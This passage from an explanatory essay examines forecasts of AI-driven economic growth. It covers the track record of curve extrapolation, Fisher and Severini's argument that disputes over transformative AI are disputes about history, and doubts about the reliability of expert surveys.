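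FAI quotes a newer forecast that will be easier to check. Elon Musk predicted that double-digit growth would arrive within 12 to 18 months and that triple-digit growth was possible within about five years. FAI fitted a simple statistical model to recent American data and found that even one quarter of growth at an annual rate of 10% would fall far outside the model's 99% range, but that a quarter at a 5% annual rate would not and so wouldn't be evidence of a new era.

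Adams, Kurzweil and von Foerster all assumed that a rising rate would keep rising, and von Foerster's formula has overestimated world population since the 1990s. Their record is a good reason to distrust dates found by extending a curve. It is weaker evidence against a future acceleration, because economists who expected growth to stop, such as Ricardo, were also wrong. Turchin's forecast of unrest around 2020 did better, but he made it only ten years ahead.

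### A dispute about how history works

The political scientists Fisher and Severini think disputes over transformative AI are largely about history. They divide the participants into transformationalists, who expect AGI to change society profoundly, and sceptics. In their view, the two sides disagree about whether a machine can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can usefully forecast, and whether innovation will speed up, continue steadily or stagnate. They argue that science can't prove an answer to any of these questions, so knowing how AI systems work doesn't make someone an authority on them.

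They also doubt that surveys of experts avoid the problem. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's style of argument and relied on surveys instead. Only 31% of the people invited responded, and about 68% of respondents came from conferences run by the surveys' creators. Many respondents may already have believed in accelerating progress, in which case Bostrom was using Kurzweil's assumptions indirectly.

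The choice between centuries and doublings supports Fisher and Severini's main claim. Two people can agree on every date and output figure, yet one can put the chance of another transition at 2% and the other at 43%, because they disagree about what causes transitions. They couldn't settle which unit to use by learning more about AI.

But Fisher and Severini go too far when they claim that evidence can't help answer any of the three questions. Whether a machine is truly intelligent hardly matters for growth, which depends on what the machine can do. Whether innovation is getting harder can partly be measured, and they themselves cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. Researchers can also measure how far AI replaces people in particular jobs. Such evidence can't prove what will happen by 2100, but it can change how likely each outcome looks.

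Fisher and Severini raise the further problem that predicting AGI can help bring it about, whereas predicting Laplace's sunrise has no effect on the sun. Companies and governments that believe AGI is inevitable will race to build it first. If AGI does become inevitable, they argue, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.
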